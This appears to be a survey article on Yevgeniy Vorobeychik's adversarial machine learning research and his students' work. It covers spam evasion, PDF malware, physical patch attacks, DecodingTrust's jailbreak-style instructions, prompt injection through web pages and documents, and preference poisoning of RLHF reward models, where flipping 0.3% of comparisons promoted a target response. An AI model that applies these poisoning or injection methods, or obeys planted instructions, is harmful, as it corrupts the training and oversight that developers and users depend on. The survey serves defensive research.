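# Yevgeniy Vorobeychik's influence through his students and collaborators in adversarial machine learning

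## Learning against an attacker who adapts: Bo Li's work from 2014 to 2026

Yevgeniy Vorobeychik is a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis who studies machine learning under attack. He uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He took his doctorate at the University of Michigan under Michael Wellman, according to *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, PhD*, a page of Vanderbilt University's medical center (VUMC). Much of his work combines computer science and economics. He received the doctorate in 2008, worked at Sandia National Laboratories from 2010 to 2013, and was an assistant professor at Vanderbilt from 2013 to 2018, and he has been in St. Louis since then, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Yevgeniy Vorobeychik*.

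Most machine learning depends on the assumption that a model will be used on data similar to its training data. Spammers and malware authors have good reason to break that assumption. To study such attackers, researchers define a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, as when a spammer rewords an email. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

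Reward models are a more recent target for poisoning. A reward model scores outputs, and developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of outputs. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person chooses a over b is 1/(1+exp(r(b)−r(a))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers fit the model by adjusting r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train an AI system to score well on the reward model, so anyone who can tamper with the comparisons can influence the system's behavior. Vorobeychik's group later studied this attack under the name preference poisoning.

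It is hard to establish how far Vorobeychik's ideas spread through his students, since a former student's success may owe little to the teacher. The strongest evidence is a later paper that uses or cites an idea. The next strongest is a later author crediting the earlier work as a source, and the weakest is a resemblance between two pieces of work. Bo Li, who did her doctoral work with Vorobeychik at Vanderbilt, is a good first case because her record has some of the strongest evidence and a great deal of the weakest.

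### The defender moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other responds to it. Here the defender commits to a model h, and the attacker then works out what gets past it. D is the data, O(h; D) is the attacks made in response to h, and u measures how well the defender does afterwards, for example the share of messages sorted correctly. The defender chooses h to maximise u(h; O(h; D)). Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) state the problem in this form in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, a study of PDF malware.

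The problem is difficult because the model appears twice in that expression. Every change to the model also changes the data it will be tested on, whereas in ordinary training the data stays fixed.

Suppose a spam filter looks only at whether certain words occur. The defender has collected 100 spam messages, all containing "money", and 100 honest ones, three of which contain "cash". Filter A blocks any message with "money" and sorts all 200 correctly. Filter B blocks messages with either word, so it wrongly blocks three honest messages and sorts 197 correctly. On this data, A looks better. But once the spammers notice that their messages are blocked and switch to "cash", A sorts only 100 of 200 correctly, while B still sorts 197, at least until the spammers find a third word that works as well. A defender who anticipates the switch would pick B, even though it does worse on the messages collected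 so far.

Others had taken this view of the problem before Vorobeychik. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wrote on adversarial classification in 2004, and Brückner and Scheffer published a Stackelberg version of prediction in 2011. Vorobeychik and Li emphasised generality. They treated O as an oracle, a procedure that returns an attack for any model it receives, and tried to build defences that would work with almost any such procedure.

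### Swapping one feature for another

The synonym-swapping spammer comes from *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014). Feature cross-substitution means replacing one feature with another that serves the same purpose. A spammer can write "cash" instead of "money", or misspell "clearance" as "claerance", which a reader barely notices. The trick also works outside email. On a Unix system, "cp file1 file2" and "cat file1 > file2" both copy a file, so a malicious script can easily evade a detector that recognizes only one of these commands by using the other.

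Their threat model starts from an ideal message, the one the spammer would send if no filter existed. The spammer looks for an altered message that passes the filter and loses as little effectiveness as possible, but can't see inside the filter and has to test it with a fixed number of messages. If even the best alteration found no longer does the job, the spammer sends the ideal message anyway.

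In 2005, Lowd and Meek proposed measuring an attacker's cost by adding up the changes to each feature, weighted by its importance. With weights of one, replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of two, because one word is deleted and another inserted. Li and Vorobeychik gave each feature a class of admissible substitutes and compared the old and new messages across that class, which reduces the cost of the same swap to zero. The older measure therefore makes spammers look more constrained than they are, and a defender who relies on it will expect too few successful evasions.

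Engineers routinely prune features that add little, because a model with too many features fits accidents in its training data. But pruning can also help attackers, who can replace a word the filter uses with a pruned one it ignores. Li and Vorobeychik tested the effect of pruning once attackers respond, on two collections of email (Enron and Ling-spam) and one of internet advertisements, with Naive Bayes, two kinds of support vector machine and neural networks. On the Enron data, they kept between 5 and 1,000 features from a pool of 3,000. The number of features that gave the lowest error tended to rise when simulated attackers were at work, and where much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could make up most of the error.

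They offered two remedies. The simpler one replaces individual words with classes, so that the filter checks whether "money" or any of its substitutes occurs. On the Enron data this often beat both versions of Brückner and Scheffer's method that they tried, but on Ling-spam it did rather poorly. The second remedy addresses the Stackelberg game directly by writing the choice of a linear filter, together with every attacker's best reply, as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. To keep this manageable, they grouped the attackers into about 100 clusters and added attacks gradually. They solved the program against the attacks known so far, computed how each representative attacker would answer the new filter, added those answers, and solved it again. This method did better than the alternatives on all three data sets. It also kept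 more features as they gave the attacker more test messages, which fits their argument about pruning.

The 2014 paper presents the method as scaling to realistic problems, but in 2016 Li and Vorobeychik said it could handle only 10 to 30 features.

### The retraining loop

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, got rid of the big program and kept its habit of adding attacks as they turn up. Their procedure, RAD, is a form of iterative retraining:

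1. Train a model on the original data, with any learning algorithm.
2. For each malicious example in those data, run the attack O against the current model and take the altered version it returns.
3. Add every altered version that is not already in the collection, labelled as malicious, and keep all the earlier ones.
4. Train again on the enlarged data, and go back to the second step. Stop when a round produces nothing new.

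If the attack can return only finitely many different examples, the loop must stop. In the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds. The method doesn't change the learning algorithm, which the authors thought was perhaps its most appealing feature.

The guarantee applies once the loop stops. Let L\* be the lowest loss that any model of the chosen kind could achieve on the training data after attackers have responded to it, and let L_R be the loss on the enlarged data in the last round. The proposition is that L\* ≤ L_R or, in the paper's terms, that retraining minimises an upper bound on optimal adversarial risk. The bound holds because no new example appeared in the last round, so every attack on the final model is already in its training data. L_R therefore includes the loss on all those attacks, plus the loss on older ones, which can only increase the total.

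The proof also shows that the final model's own loss under attack is at most L_R, which a practitioner would find more useful than the proposition itself. A low final L_R therefore means that the model has low loss under attack, but a high one is almost uninformative because the theorem doesn't limit the gap between the two sides of the bound.

Li and colleagues acknowledge limits to the guarantee. For many threat models, finding the best evasion is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large cases. The defender then has to use an approximate attack inside the loop, and the theorem doesn't cover a real attacker who searches better. The proof also requires the attack to return a single answer, and it fails if the defender removes or down-weights the added examples to restore the balance between spam and legitimate mail. They addressed part of the problem with a search that changes one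 randomly chosen feature at a time, from several random starting points. For that search they proved a weaker bound, which holds with a stated probability and includes an extra term for the chance that the search misses the best attack.

On Enron data reduced to 30 features, the loop did nearly as well as the 2014 program and ran far faster. It also handled data too large for the program, with 2,000 word features on Enron and the 784 pixels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with three hidden layers all kept high accuracy, however small the penalty set on the attacker for altering a message. On data without attacks, the retrained models were never significantly worse than ordinary ones.

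The most interesting test replaced the computed attacker with a model of human attackers. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik had earlier asked volunteers to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, and had fitted a model to their attempts. Using that model as O in the loop produced a noticeably more robust filter. The volunteers were also much weaker attackers than the optimizing algorithm. Li and colleagues inferred that automated attacks probably overstate the danger in many settings, though ten emails are weak evidence for that.

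A larger doubt about nearly all these results is that the attackers, apart from the volunteers, edited lists of numbers rather than working emails or programs. A model hardened against the first kind of attack may not withstand the second. Tong, Li, Vorobeychik and their co-authors used a version of this loop to study that question with PDF malware.

Li and Vorobeychik also studied poisoning in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, written with Chang Liu and Alina Oprea. The paper's method fits a regression to partly poisoned data, assuming that a few underlying patterns account for most of the variation in the features. Northeastern University's *Adversarial Machine Learning* lists it as the best paper of a 2017 workshop on AI and security.

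### What other researchers took from it

Citations of the 2014 paper by outsiders are easy to find. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) cites it and addresses the same problem of choosing features when someone is trying to evade the classifier. *Adversarial classification* (2018), which applies a different style of decision analysis, cites both it and a companion paper by the same pair on randomized classifiers. These citations show that other researchers knew the work, but not that they built on it.

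The clearest reuse of the retraining loop is in the PDF malware study, where Tong and colleagues chose it because it was the only defence they could apply uniformly to all their detectors and attacks. Li and Vorobeychik both co-wrote that study, so it is good evidence that the idea was reused within the laboratory but little evidence of its influence elsewhere.

Adversarial training, now a standard defence for neural networks, predates the 2016 Vanderbilt paper by Li and colleagues. The paper cites Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who had used adversarial examples in training in 2014, and Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, who had already proposed an iterative version. Li and colleagues claim only to contribute a systematic loop for any learner and any attack, with an accompanying theorem. The only evidence linking their method to what most of the field does is that the two are similar and draw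 on the same earlier work.

### Li on her own

Li finished her thesis, *Secure learning in adversarial environments* (2016), and went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral researcher with the computer security specialist Dawn Song. Some of the work people associate with Li dates from there, including the stickers that made an image classifier misread a stop sign, and Song and their other co-authors have a better claim than Vorobeychik to share the credit for it. In April 2019, by then on the faculty of the University of Illinois, Li gave a talk in Chicago with the same title as her thesis and the same premise, that learning systems go wrong when they assume test data will resemble training data. She evidently saw her work as continuous, though that is not quite the same as crediting Vorobeychik with the continuity.

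The University of Illinois page *Bo Li* lists her as an associate professor whose interests include game theory, privacy, security and trustworthy machine learning. (AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid*, a directory of US research institutes, lists her as an associate professor at the University of Chicago, where she has also held a post.) Three of her later works, on certification, language models and agents, show how much of the Vanderbilt approach she kept.

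The Illinois page also lists a first prize in the 2022 international competition for verifying neural networks. Part of the winning program came from *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which Li co-authored. An attacker may change an image in any way up to a fixed size, and the verifier must prove that no such change alters the label. This guarantee is stronger than that of retraining, which covers only the attacks that O finds. The program computes upper and lower bounds layer by layer through the network, and the paper tightened these bounds with cutting planes, extra linear constraints that rule out impossible values without losing possible ones. It was the first verifier to solve every problem in oval20, a standard benchmark, and on another, oval21, it verified twice as many cases as the previous year's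 best tool. The method draws on integer programming, as the 2014 work did, but integer programming is common throughout computer science, so the link to Vorobeychik is only a resemblance. Credit for the verifier belongs first to Huan Zhang and the group that had been developing it.

In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang, Chen, Pei and colleagues, including Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Li as senior author, turned to language models. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight angles, including toxicity, bias, privacy and robustness to adversarial inputs. The attacker can write the user's prompt and, in some tests, also the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the model. For toxicity, they measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a text was toxic. This happened less than 32% of the time for both models under harmless instructions, but nearly 100% of the time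 under instructions designed to break their restraint. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on ordinary tests but more vulnerable under attack, perhaps because it followed misleading instructions more exactly. Both models are long out of date, though the testing method has lasted better. As in the thesis, performance on ordinary inputs was a bad guide to performance against an opponent. But the researchers tested the models without training them, so the work has nothing like the loop and resembles the thesis only in outlook.

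Chen, Kang and Li (2025) returned to building defences with *ShieldAgent*, a guard for AI agents that browse the web and act for a user. The attacker tries to steer the agent into a harmful action, for instance through text planted on a page. The guard extracts checkable rules from written safety policies, looks up those relevant to each action the agent proposes, and assesses whether the action breaks them. They tested it on about 3,000 pairs of instructions and recorded actions from six web environments. It caught 90.1% of the violations, beat earlier guards by 11.3% on average across several benchmarks, and needed 64.7% fewer calls to a language model. These results are good, but they come from a fixed set of recordings, which can't adapt to the guard. In terms of the Stackelberg game, the defender has moved and the attacker hasn't yet replied. The 2016 experiments were small, but they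 were a harder test in this respect because the attacker could respond to the defence.

Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* describes Li's current project, a virtual environment in which algorithms attack AI agents automatically. The project focuses on how much access to a model an evaluator needs for different levels of testing. The spammer of 2014, who could send only a limited number of test messages, faced a similar problem as an attacker. This is also only a resemblance, though a closer one than most.

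Li started Virtue AI entirely with people from her later circle. *Virtue AI*, a page by its investor Lightspeed, dates the company to 2024 and lists Li as chief executive and Song, Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin as the other founders. The company sold businesses automated attacks on their own AI systems and guards to run alongside them, and announced $30 million in funding. In June 2026 Meta hired Li, Song, Koyejo and part of their team into its Superintelligence Labs, as Axios reported in *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). By October 2 Meta was letting go of the people it had hired from the company, and a spokesman attributed this to clashing work styles, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*.

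## Attacks that can be carried out in practice: Liang Tong and Tong Wu, from 2017

A PDF malware detector classifies a list of features that software extracts from the file, such as the file's size or whether it contains a certain kind of object. Researchers can therefore simulate an attacker in two ways. In a feature-space attack model, the attacker changes the features directly, with a penalty for changes or a limit on their size. In a realizable attack, the attacker changes the actual file, which must still do its damage when someone opens it.

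Feature-space attacks are much easier to compute, and nearly all work on hardening models relied on them. But they can allow changes that are impossible in a real file. For example, adding an object to a PDF makes the file bigger, but a feature-space attack can add the object and shrink the file at the same time. They can also mismeasure how much a change interferes with the malware. Padding a program with instructions that do nothing may alter many feature values and leave the malware intact, while removing a single JavaScript tag may disable it.

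Two of Vorobeychik's students, Liang Tong and Tong Wu, tested whether a model hardened against a feature-space attack also withstands one that can be carried out in practice. Tong worked on PDF malware and Wu on images.

### Four PDF detectors

Tong and colleagues first posted their study in 2017 and published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. Of the four detectors they studied, SL2013 and its successor Hidost use a PDF's structure, meaning the paths by which its objects refer to one another. SL2013 checks for 6,087 such paths, while Hidost merges similar paths and checks for 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata. PDFRate-R keeps these features as numbers, while PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero.

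They used EvadeML for the realizable attack. This existing program makes random edits to a malicious PDF and keeps the variants that the detector rates as most harmless. It runs the variants in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to confirm that they still behave maliciously.

Tong and colleagues hardened the detectors by iterative retraining, once with a feature-space attack and once with EvadeML. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files they had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of those files for which the attack failed.

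| Detector | Original | Retrained on feature-space attack | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | not needed |

For the two structural detectors, feature-space retraining helped a good deal, but EvadeML still succeeded on 30 to 38 files in 100. The last column shows that these detectors could have been made more robust. For PDFRate-R, feature-space retraining did slightly better than training on the real attack, though a gap of four files means little. However, the retrained PDFRate-R caught noticeably less ordinary malware when the permitted false-alarm rate was very low. The answer to the students' question therefore depended on the features, and nobody could have worked it out from the mathematics of the attack.

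### Features an attacker has to keep

Tong and colleagues then tried to fix the feature-space model while keeping its convenience. They defined a conserved feature as one that an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the malicious function. An example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file.

To find these features, they deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran the modified file in the sandbox. If the file still behaved maliciously, the corresponding feature was dispensable. They tested the remaining objects again by replacing each with a harmless one. The results varied between files, so they dropped a feature from the common list if the files that stayed malicious without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Their definition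 of a conserved feature covers only yes-or-no features, so it doesn't apply to PDFRate-R.

Ordinary statistical methods would have missed most of the conserved features, because they look for features that separate malicious files from harmless ones. Some of the best features for that purpose, such as whether the file names an author, reflect attackers' carelessness and are easy for them to change. A feature that malware needs, such as the object that lists a document's pages, may be just as common in harmless files. When the researchers used a standard method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved. They had to let it keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones.

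They repeated the feature-space retraining but barred the simulated attacker from changing the conserved features. Robustness rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. PDFRate-B stayed at 100% and regained most of the accuracy on ordinary files that it had lost in feature-space retraining. The restriction plausibly helps because an unrestricted attacker "evades" detection partly by deleting the malware, and retraining then teaches the detector to flag harmless files.

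The choice of conserved features affected the two detectors differently. With only the JavaScript-related features protected, SL2013 reached 100%, better than with the full list, but Hidost fell to 53%, worse than with no rule. A defender also can't just discard the other features. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a 4% false alarm rate.

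### Unfamiliar attacks

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so Tong and colleagues also tested five others. The detectors retrained on EvadeML did badly. Against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, their robustness was 0% in most cases, while the detectors retrained in feature space with conserved features stayed at 100%. Another attack, which exploited a flaw in the software that extracts PDFRate's features, defeated a detector built on conserved features alone every time and reduced the robustness of the EvadeML-trained PDFRate-R to 30%. The detectors retrained in feature space were still 98% or 100% robust, even though the attack got around the conserved features meant to make them robust.

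The study's most useful result for a defender is probably that training on one real attack, even a strong one, can produce a detector that recognizes little else, while training on the cruder abstract attacker gave broader protection. But MalGAN produced lists of features, not working PDFs, although the researchers thought the files would be easy to build. EvadeML was so slow that they retrained with it on only 40 malicious files, and a wider selection might have narrowed the gap in protection. An attack that hides malicious code inside harmless PDFs also exposed a weakness in the structural detectors that retraining didn't fully fix.

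### Stickers and eyeglass frames

The PDF study ended with the same question for computer vision, where the realizable attack changes a physical object before a camera records it. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) addressed this question in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* and cited the PDF study as the precedent. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2020.

The usual attack model for images lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, for instance by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. This suits tampering that is meant to go unnoticed. A sticker on a stop sign changes only a few pixels, but drastically, and people dismiss it as vandalism. The eyeglass frames that Wu and colleagues used, patterned to confuse face recognition, covered 6.5% of the image. A limit high enough to allow such changes at every pixel would let the attacker repaint the whole picture,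 and ordinary adversarial training already failed to make progress at a limit of 16.

They tested two leading defences. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked images, and randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. Against strong eyeglass attacks, the best adversarially trained model identified fewer than 40% of faces, and smoothing fewer than 20%. Even without an attack, that adversarially trained model identified fewer than 70%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended model. Both defences worked much better against the small, spread-out changes they were designed for. The problem, as with SL2013, was therefore that the models were trained against one kind of attack and tested against another.

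Their replacement, the rectangular occlusion attack, places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with an adversarially chosen pattern. Like the eyeglass and sticker attacks, it covers a limited part of the picture, though eyeglasses aren't rectangular and a real attacker can't put a sticker just anywhere. Trying every pattern in every position would take too long, so Wu and colleagues first slid a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it did the most damage, then worked out the pattern for that position only. A faster version shortlisted positions by how sensitive the model was to the pixels there. The researchers then trained models on the resulting images.

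On stop signs under strong attack, the best conventional adversarial training was less than 50% accurate and smoothing was slightly above 60%. The new defence exceeded 90%, or about 85% with the faster search. It still recognized every untouched stop sign and about 95% of traffic signs in general, a few points below the undefended model. It also far outperformed the older methods against the eyeglass frames and against patches, printed patterns that an attacker can stick on any object. On faces, it remained effective even when the patch covered 20% of the image.

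The tests were small, with only 40 stop signs, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points, and faces from ten people. The researchers also pasted the stickers and glasses onto digital images. They argued that this favors the attacker, who in the real world must also cope with printing and viewing angles. That argument is fair for these particular attacks, but it does not cover other kinds of objects on the face. The researchers did not provide a certificate for the defence, the kind of proof that Li's verifier supplies for changes of limited size, and left that as an open question.

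### The mask test

Tong turned to face recognition during an internship at NEC Laboratories America. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), with Vorobeychik as last author, presents a framework for testing face recognition systems. The framework varies the kind of change made to the image, what the attacker knows about the system, whether the attacker wants to avoid recognition or pass as someone else, and whether one pattern has to work on many faces.

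They applied it to five systems. Knowing a system's neural architecture helped an attacker far more than knowing its training data. Stickers fooled FaceNet, one of the five, 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the architecture, but 1% when the attacker knew only the data.

They also retrained all five systems with the occlusion defense and attacked them again, this time also using face masks printed with a coarse grid of colors. The masks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. VGGFace, the network Wu had used, still resisted stickers and glasses more than 70% of the time but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, retraining cut the masks' success rate from 100% to 24% but helped much less against stickers and glasses.

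Size alone doesn't explain this, since the stickers covered about a fifth of the image and VGGFace withstood them. Whatever the cause, the 2019 paper's suggestion of a generic defence against physical attacks looks too strong. Tong and Vorobeychik deserve credit for publishing a result that counts against their own method.

*RobFR* (2020), a face-recognition benchmark whose later version discusses FaceSec, mainly uses the older small-change limits instead. It argues that a patch's success depends on its position, shape and scale on each face, which makes fair comparisons across thousands of photographs difficult. This is a reasonable concern for a benchmark, but an attacker can choose the position and shape, so leaving out those choices makes the test fairer but less relevant to real attacks.

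### The same question in other hands

The clearest case of reuse by outside researchers is the rectangular attack. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) credits the attack to Wu and colleagues and uses it to test a new defence on two standard image collections.

The best general theory of realizable attacks has no such link. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call them problem-space attacks and set four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the edits, the object must keep its function, it must look plausible to a person, and the changes must survive automatic clean-up. If an attacker wants to change a program's features x by δ, a real edit usually produces x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. For example, adding a function call may also require importing the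 code it depends on.

They proved that a realizable attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching constraints. This helps to explain Tong's results on unfamiliar attacks. A detector that can't be evaded in feature space can't be evaded in reality either, provided that the simulated attacker can do everything a real one can. In practice that condition is hard to meet. Their own attack on Android malware evaded both an ordinary detector and one hardened in feature space every time the editing tool finished without an error. They cite EvadeML but not the PDF study, so the only connection to Vorobeychik's group is that the work is similar.

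Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, studied Tong's question in three fields. Training on unrealistic attacks protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), gave limited help with text, and didn't help with Windows malware, however many examples they added. They found that unrealistic examples help when they change the features in the same direction as the realistic attack and by about as much. The botnet result is less surprising because the "realistic" attack there also changed features, though under constraints. Training on unrealistic attacks is still appealing because the realistic ones took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to compute.

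Others supplied the missing certificates for patches within months. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed that simple attacks broke most existing defences that clean up the image beforehand, and offered the first certified defence against patches. It correctly classified fewer than half of the unattacked images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Levine and Feizi (2020) raised certified accuracy on that set by more than 27 percentage points in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and 86% accuracy on unattacked images.

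The 60% isn't directly comparable with the 90% on stop signs, because it is the share of images that no patch of that size can cause to be misclassified, whereas the 90% is the share that survived the attacks Wu and colleagues tried. *PatchCleanser* (2021) can certify any image classifier, and work on certificates continued with *CertMask* (2025). These defences answer the question that Wu's paper left open, but the timing alone doesn't show that the paper prompted them.

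### Tong and Wu afterwards

Tong's later work is hard to trace. The bibliography page *Liang Tong* includes a 2024 paper on cleaning poisoned graph data, which would fit the interests of Vorobeychik's group. But the list begins in 2004 and also includes a paper on tracking vessels, so it may well combine papers by several people of that name.

Wu went to Princeton for a doctorate with Prateek Mittal and turned to language models. These models receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, so they may follow an instruction planted in a document. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels each token, a word or piece of a word, by its source. A model already represents each token as a vector. The method adds a second learned vector that depends on whether the token comes from the developer's instructions,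 the user, outside data or the model's own output. The word "delete" then has one representation in a user's request and another in a web page, and training can teach the model to treat them differently.

Other researchers have built on this quickly. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares a rival method against it, and *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds another set of learned vectors to it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adopts it for five levels of authority in an open 8-billion-parameter model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites it along with a 2025 paper by Wu, Mittal and others on controlling reasoning models by intervening in their thinking.

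This is good evidence of Wu's own influence. An attacker who hides an instruction in a document resembles one who puts a sticker on a sign, but that resemblance is the only visible link to the work in St. Louis. Vorobeychik did not co-write either paper, and Wu's co-authors, including Mittal, have a better claim than he does to share the credit.

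## From attacked agents to poisoned preferences: Junlin Wu, 2022 to 2026

Junlin Wu, a doctoral student of Vorobeychik's in St. Louis (and a different person from Tong Wu), began with attacks on programs that drive cars or play games. A traffic-sign classifier makes one decision per image, but these programs make hundreds, and each decision changes the situation they face next, so a single misread observation can start a chain of mistakes. Junlin Wu then turned to attacks on the data used to teach AI systems what people want.

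### Agents under attack

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high total reward. The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself, for instance by slightly changing every pixel of a video game screen. This amounts to an evasion attack at every step.

Adversarial training had helped these agents less than it helped classifiers. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) found that the obvious remedy, starting with tiny disturbances and gradually increasing them, worked extremely poorly. Their own method trains several copies of the agent at each disturbance level and passes on only the best one, so that one bad run doesn't spoil later training. If that copy already withstands the next few levels, training can skip them. In the game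 Pong, the agent played almost perfectly with disturbances of up to 25 on a 255-point scale, while the best earlier method was robust only up to 5.

The method resembles the 2016 retraining loop, with the attacks getting stronger as training proceeds. The paper cites the PDF malware study only in a long list of work on adversarial training, and cites other researchers' work on graded training as its inspiration.

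Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) used proofs instead of tests in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. They trained controllers that software can prove safe over the first K steps, using tools from the same family as the verifier that Huan Zhang and Bo Li worked on. Given a box of starting states, the verifier computes another box containing every state the system could reach after k steps. If that box doesn't touch the unsafe region, no starting state in the first box leads to an unsafe state at step k.

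These boxes get looser as k grows, so a safe controller can still fail the check. The researchers therefore trained the controller to pass it, by adding a penalty for overlap with the unsafe region. Suppose an obstacle occupies positions 4 to 6 on a line, and the verifier bounds the vehicle's position between l and u. The penalty is max(u − 4, 0) × max(6 − l, 0). A range of 1 to 5 gives a penalty of 1 × 5 = 5, and a range of 1 to 3 gives a penalty of 0. Training extended k one step at a time and revisited regions that had come close to failing, because an adjustment that helps at step 30 may make step 10 unsafe. When one controller couldn't cover every starting state, they trained several.

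In five simulated driving and drone tasks, the proofs covered up to about ten times as many steps as those for earlier methods. However, they apply to a neural network model of the vehicle, so their reliability for the vehicle itself depends on how accurate that model is, and they don't cover anything after step K.

### Attacking the goal

Both projects assume that the reward is correct. If someone has tampered with it, a robust agent will reliably pursue the wrong goal. Wu's dissertation, *Trustworthy Autonomy Through Robust Control and Alignment* (2025), combines the work on control with a study of such tampering.

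The main paper on preference poisoning is *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The attacker can reverse at most B of the comparisons a developer uses to train a reward model, but can't change the outcomes that people compare. The attacker aims either to promote a target outcome, such as a harmful answer or the attacker's own product, or to demote one, such as a competitor's product or accurate information about vaccines. A reversed preference can be harder to spot than a wrong label on a photograph of a cat, because people disagree about which of two answers is better and the reversal may just look like an unusual opinion.

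For a promotion attack with a single target c, the problem is to choose the flips δ that

maximise Pr[R_θ(c) ≥ R_θ(x)], where θ minimises L(D̃(δ), θ).

Here x is a randomly drawn alternative, R_θ(c) and R_θ(x) are the scores of the two outcomes, D̃(δ) is the data after the flips, and L measures how badly the scores fit people's recorded choices. The problem has two levels because the attacker controls the labels while the developer's training determines the scores. The attacker moves first and the developer unwittingly responds by training on the altered data, which reverses the order of moves in Li's spam game.

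An attacker can't try every combination, since one data set had 4,500 comparisons and there are more than 10^100 ways to choose 45 of them. Wu and colleagues developed two kinds of attack that avoid this search. Gradient-based attacks treat the labels as if they could change by degrees and estimate how much changing each one would move the trained model towards the attacker's goal. This takes so much computation that it becomes impractical for large models. Rank-by-distance attacks simply favor comparisons involving outcomes similar to the target.

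The researchers tested these attacks on simulated robots, Atari games, Amazon product reviews and harmlessness comparisons for LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They made the task hard by promoting the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest. The table shows the best promotion attack in each case.

| Setting | Comparisons flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model safety | 0.3% | 100% |
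| Amazon, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Amazon, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Amazon, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 5% | over 60% |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 10% | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2D (simulated robots) | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The language model result is the most alarming, but it depends heavily on the data. The same responses recur in many comparisons, so an attacker can reverse much of the evidence about one response with few flips. The researchers also ran that experiment only once, because of its cost, but ran the others five times. The robot and Atari results are probably a better guide to data with less repetition.

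Gradient-based attacks usually worked best on the simulated robots. The ranking methods, which take less computation, did better on Amazon reviews with a neural network and were the only ones that could run on the language model. The attacks generally reduced the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons only slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss them.

The researchers also ran RLHF with the poisoned reward models. Without an attack, the language model picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. That rose to 93% with 1% of the comparisons flipped, and 99% with 5% flipped.

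### How the defences did

Wu and colleagues tried four existing defences. Spectral outlier detection and Meta-Sift look for anomalous data and remove it. A third trains a model, discards the comparisons it fits worst, and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, randomizes labels and then corrects for the randomness statistically.

Meta-Sift was too slow to run on the language model, and the three defences they could test there made little difference, even with only 0.3% of the comparisons flipped. ALIBI did best elsewhere. With 10% of the Amazon comparisons flipped, it cut the success of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and the success of demotion attacks to about 40%. It also helped on two of the three simulated robots.

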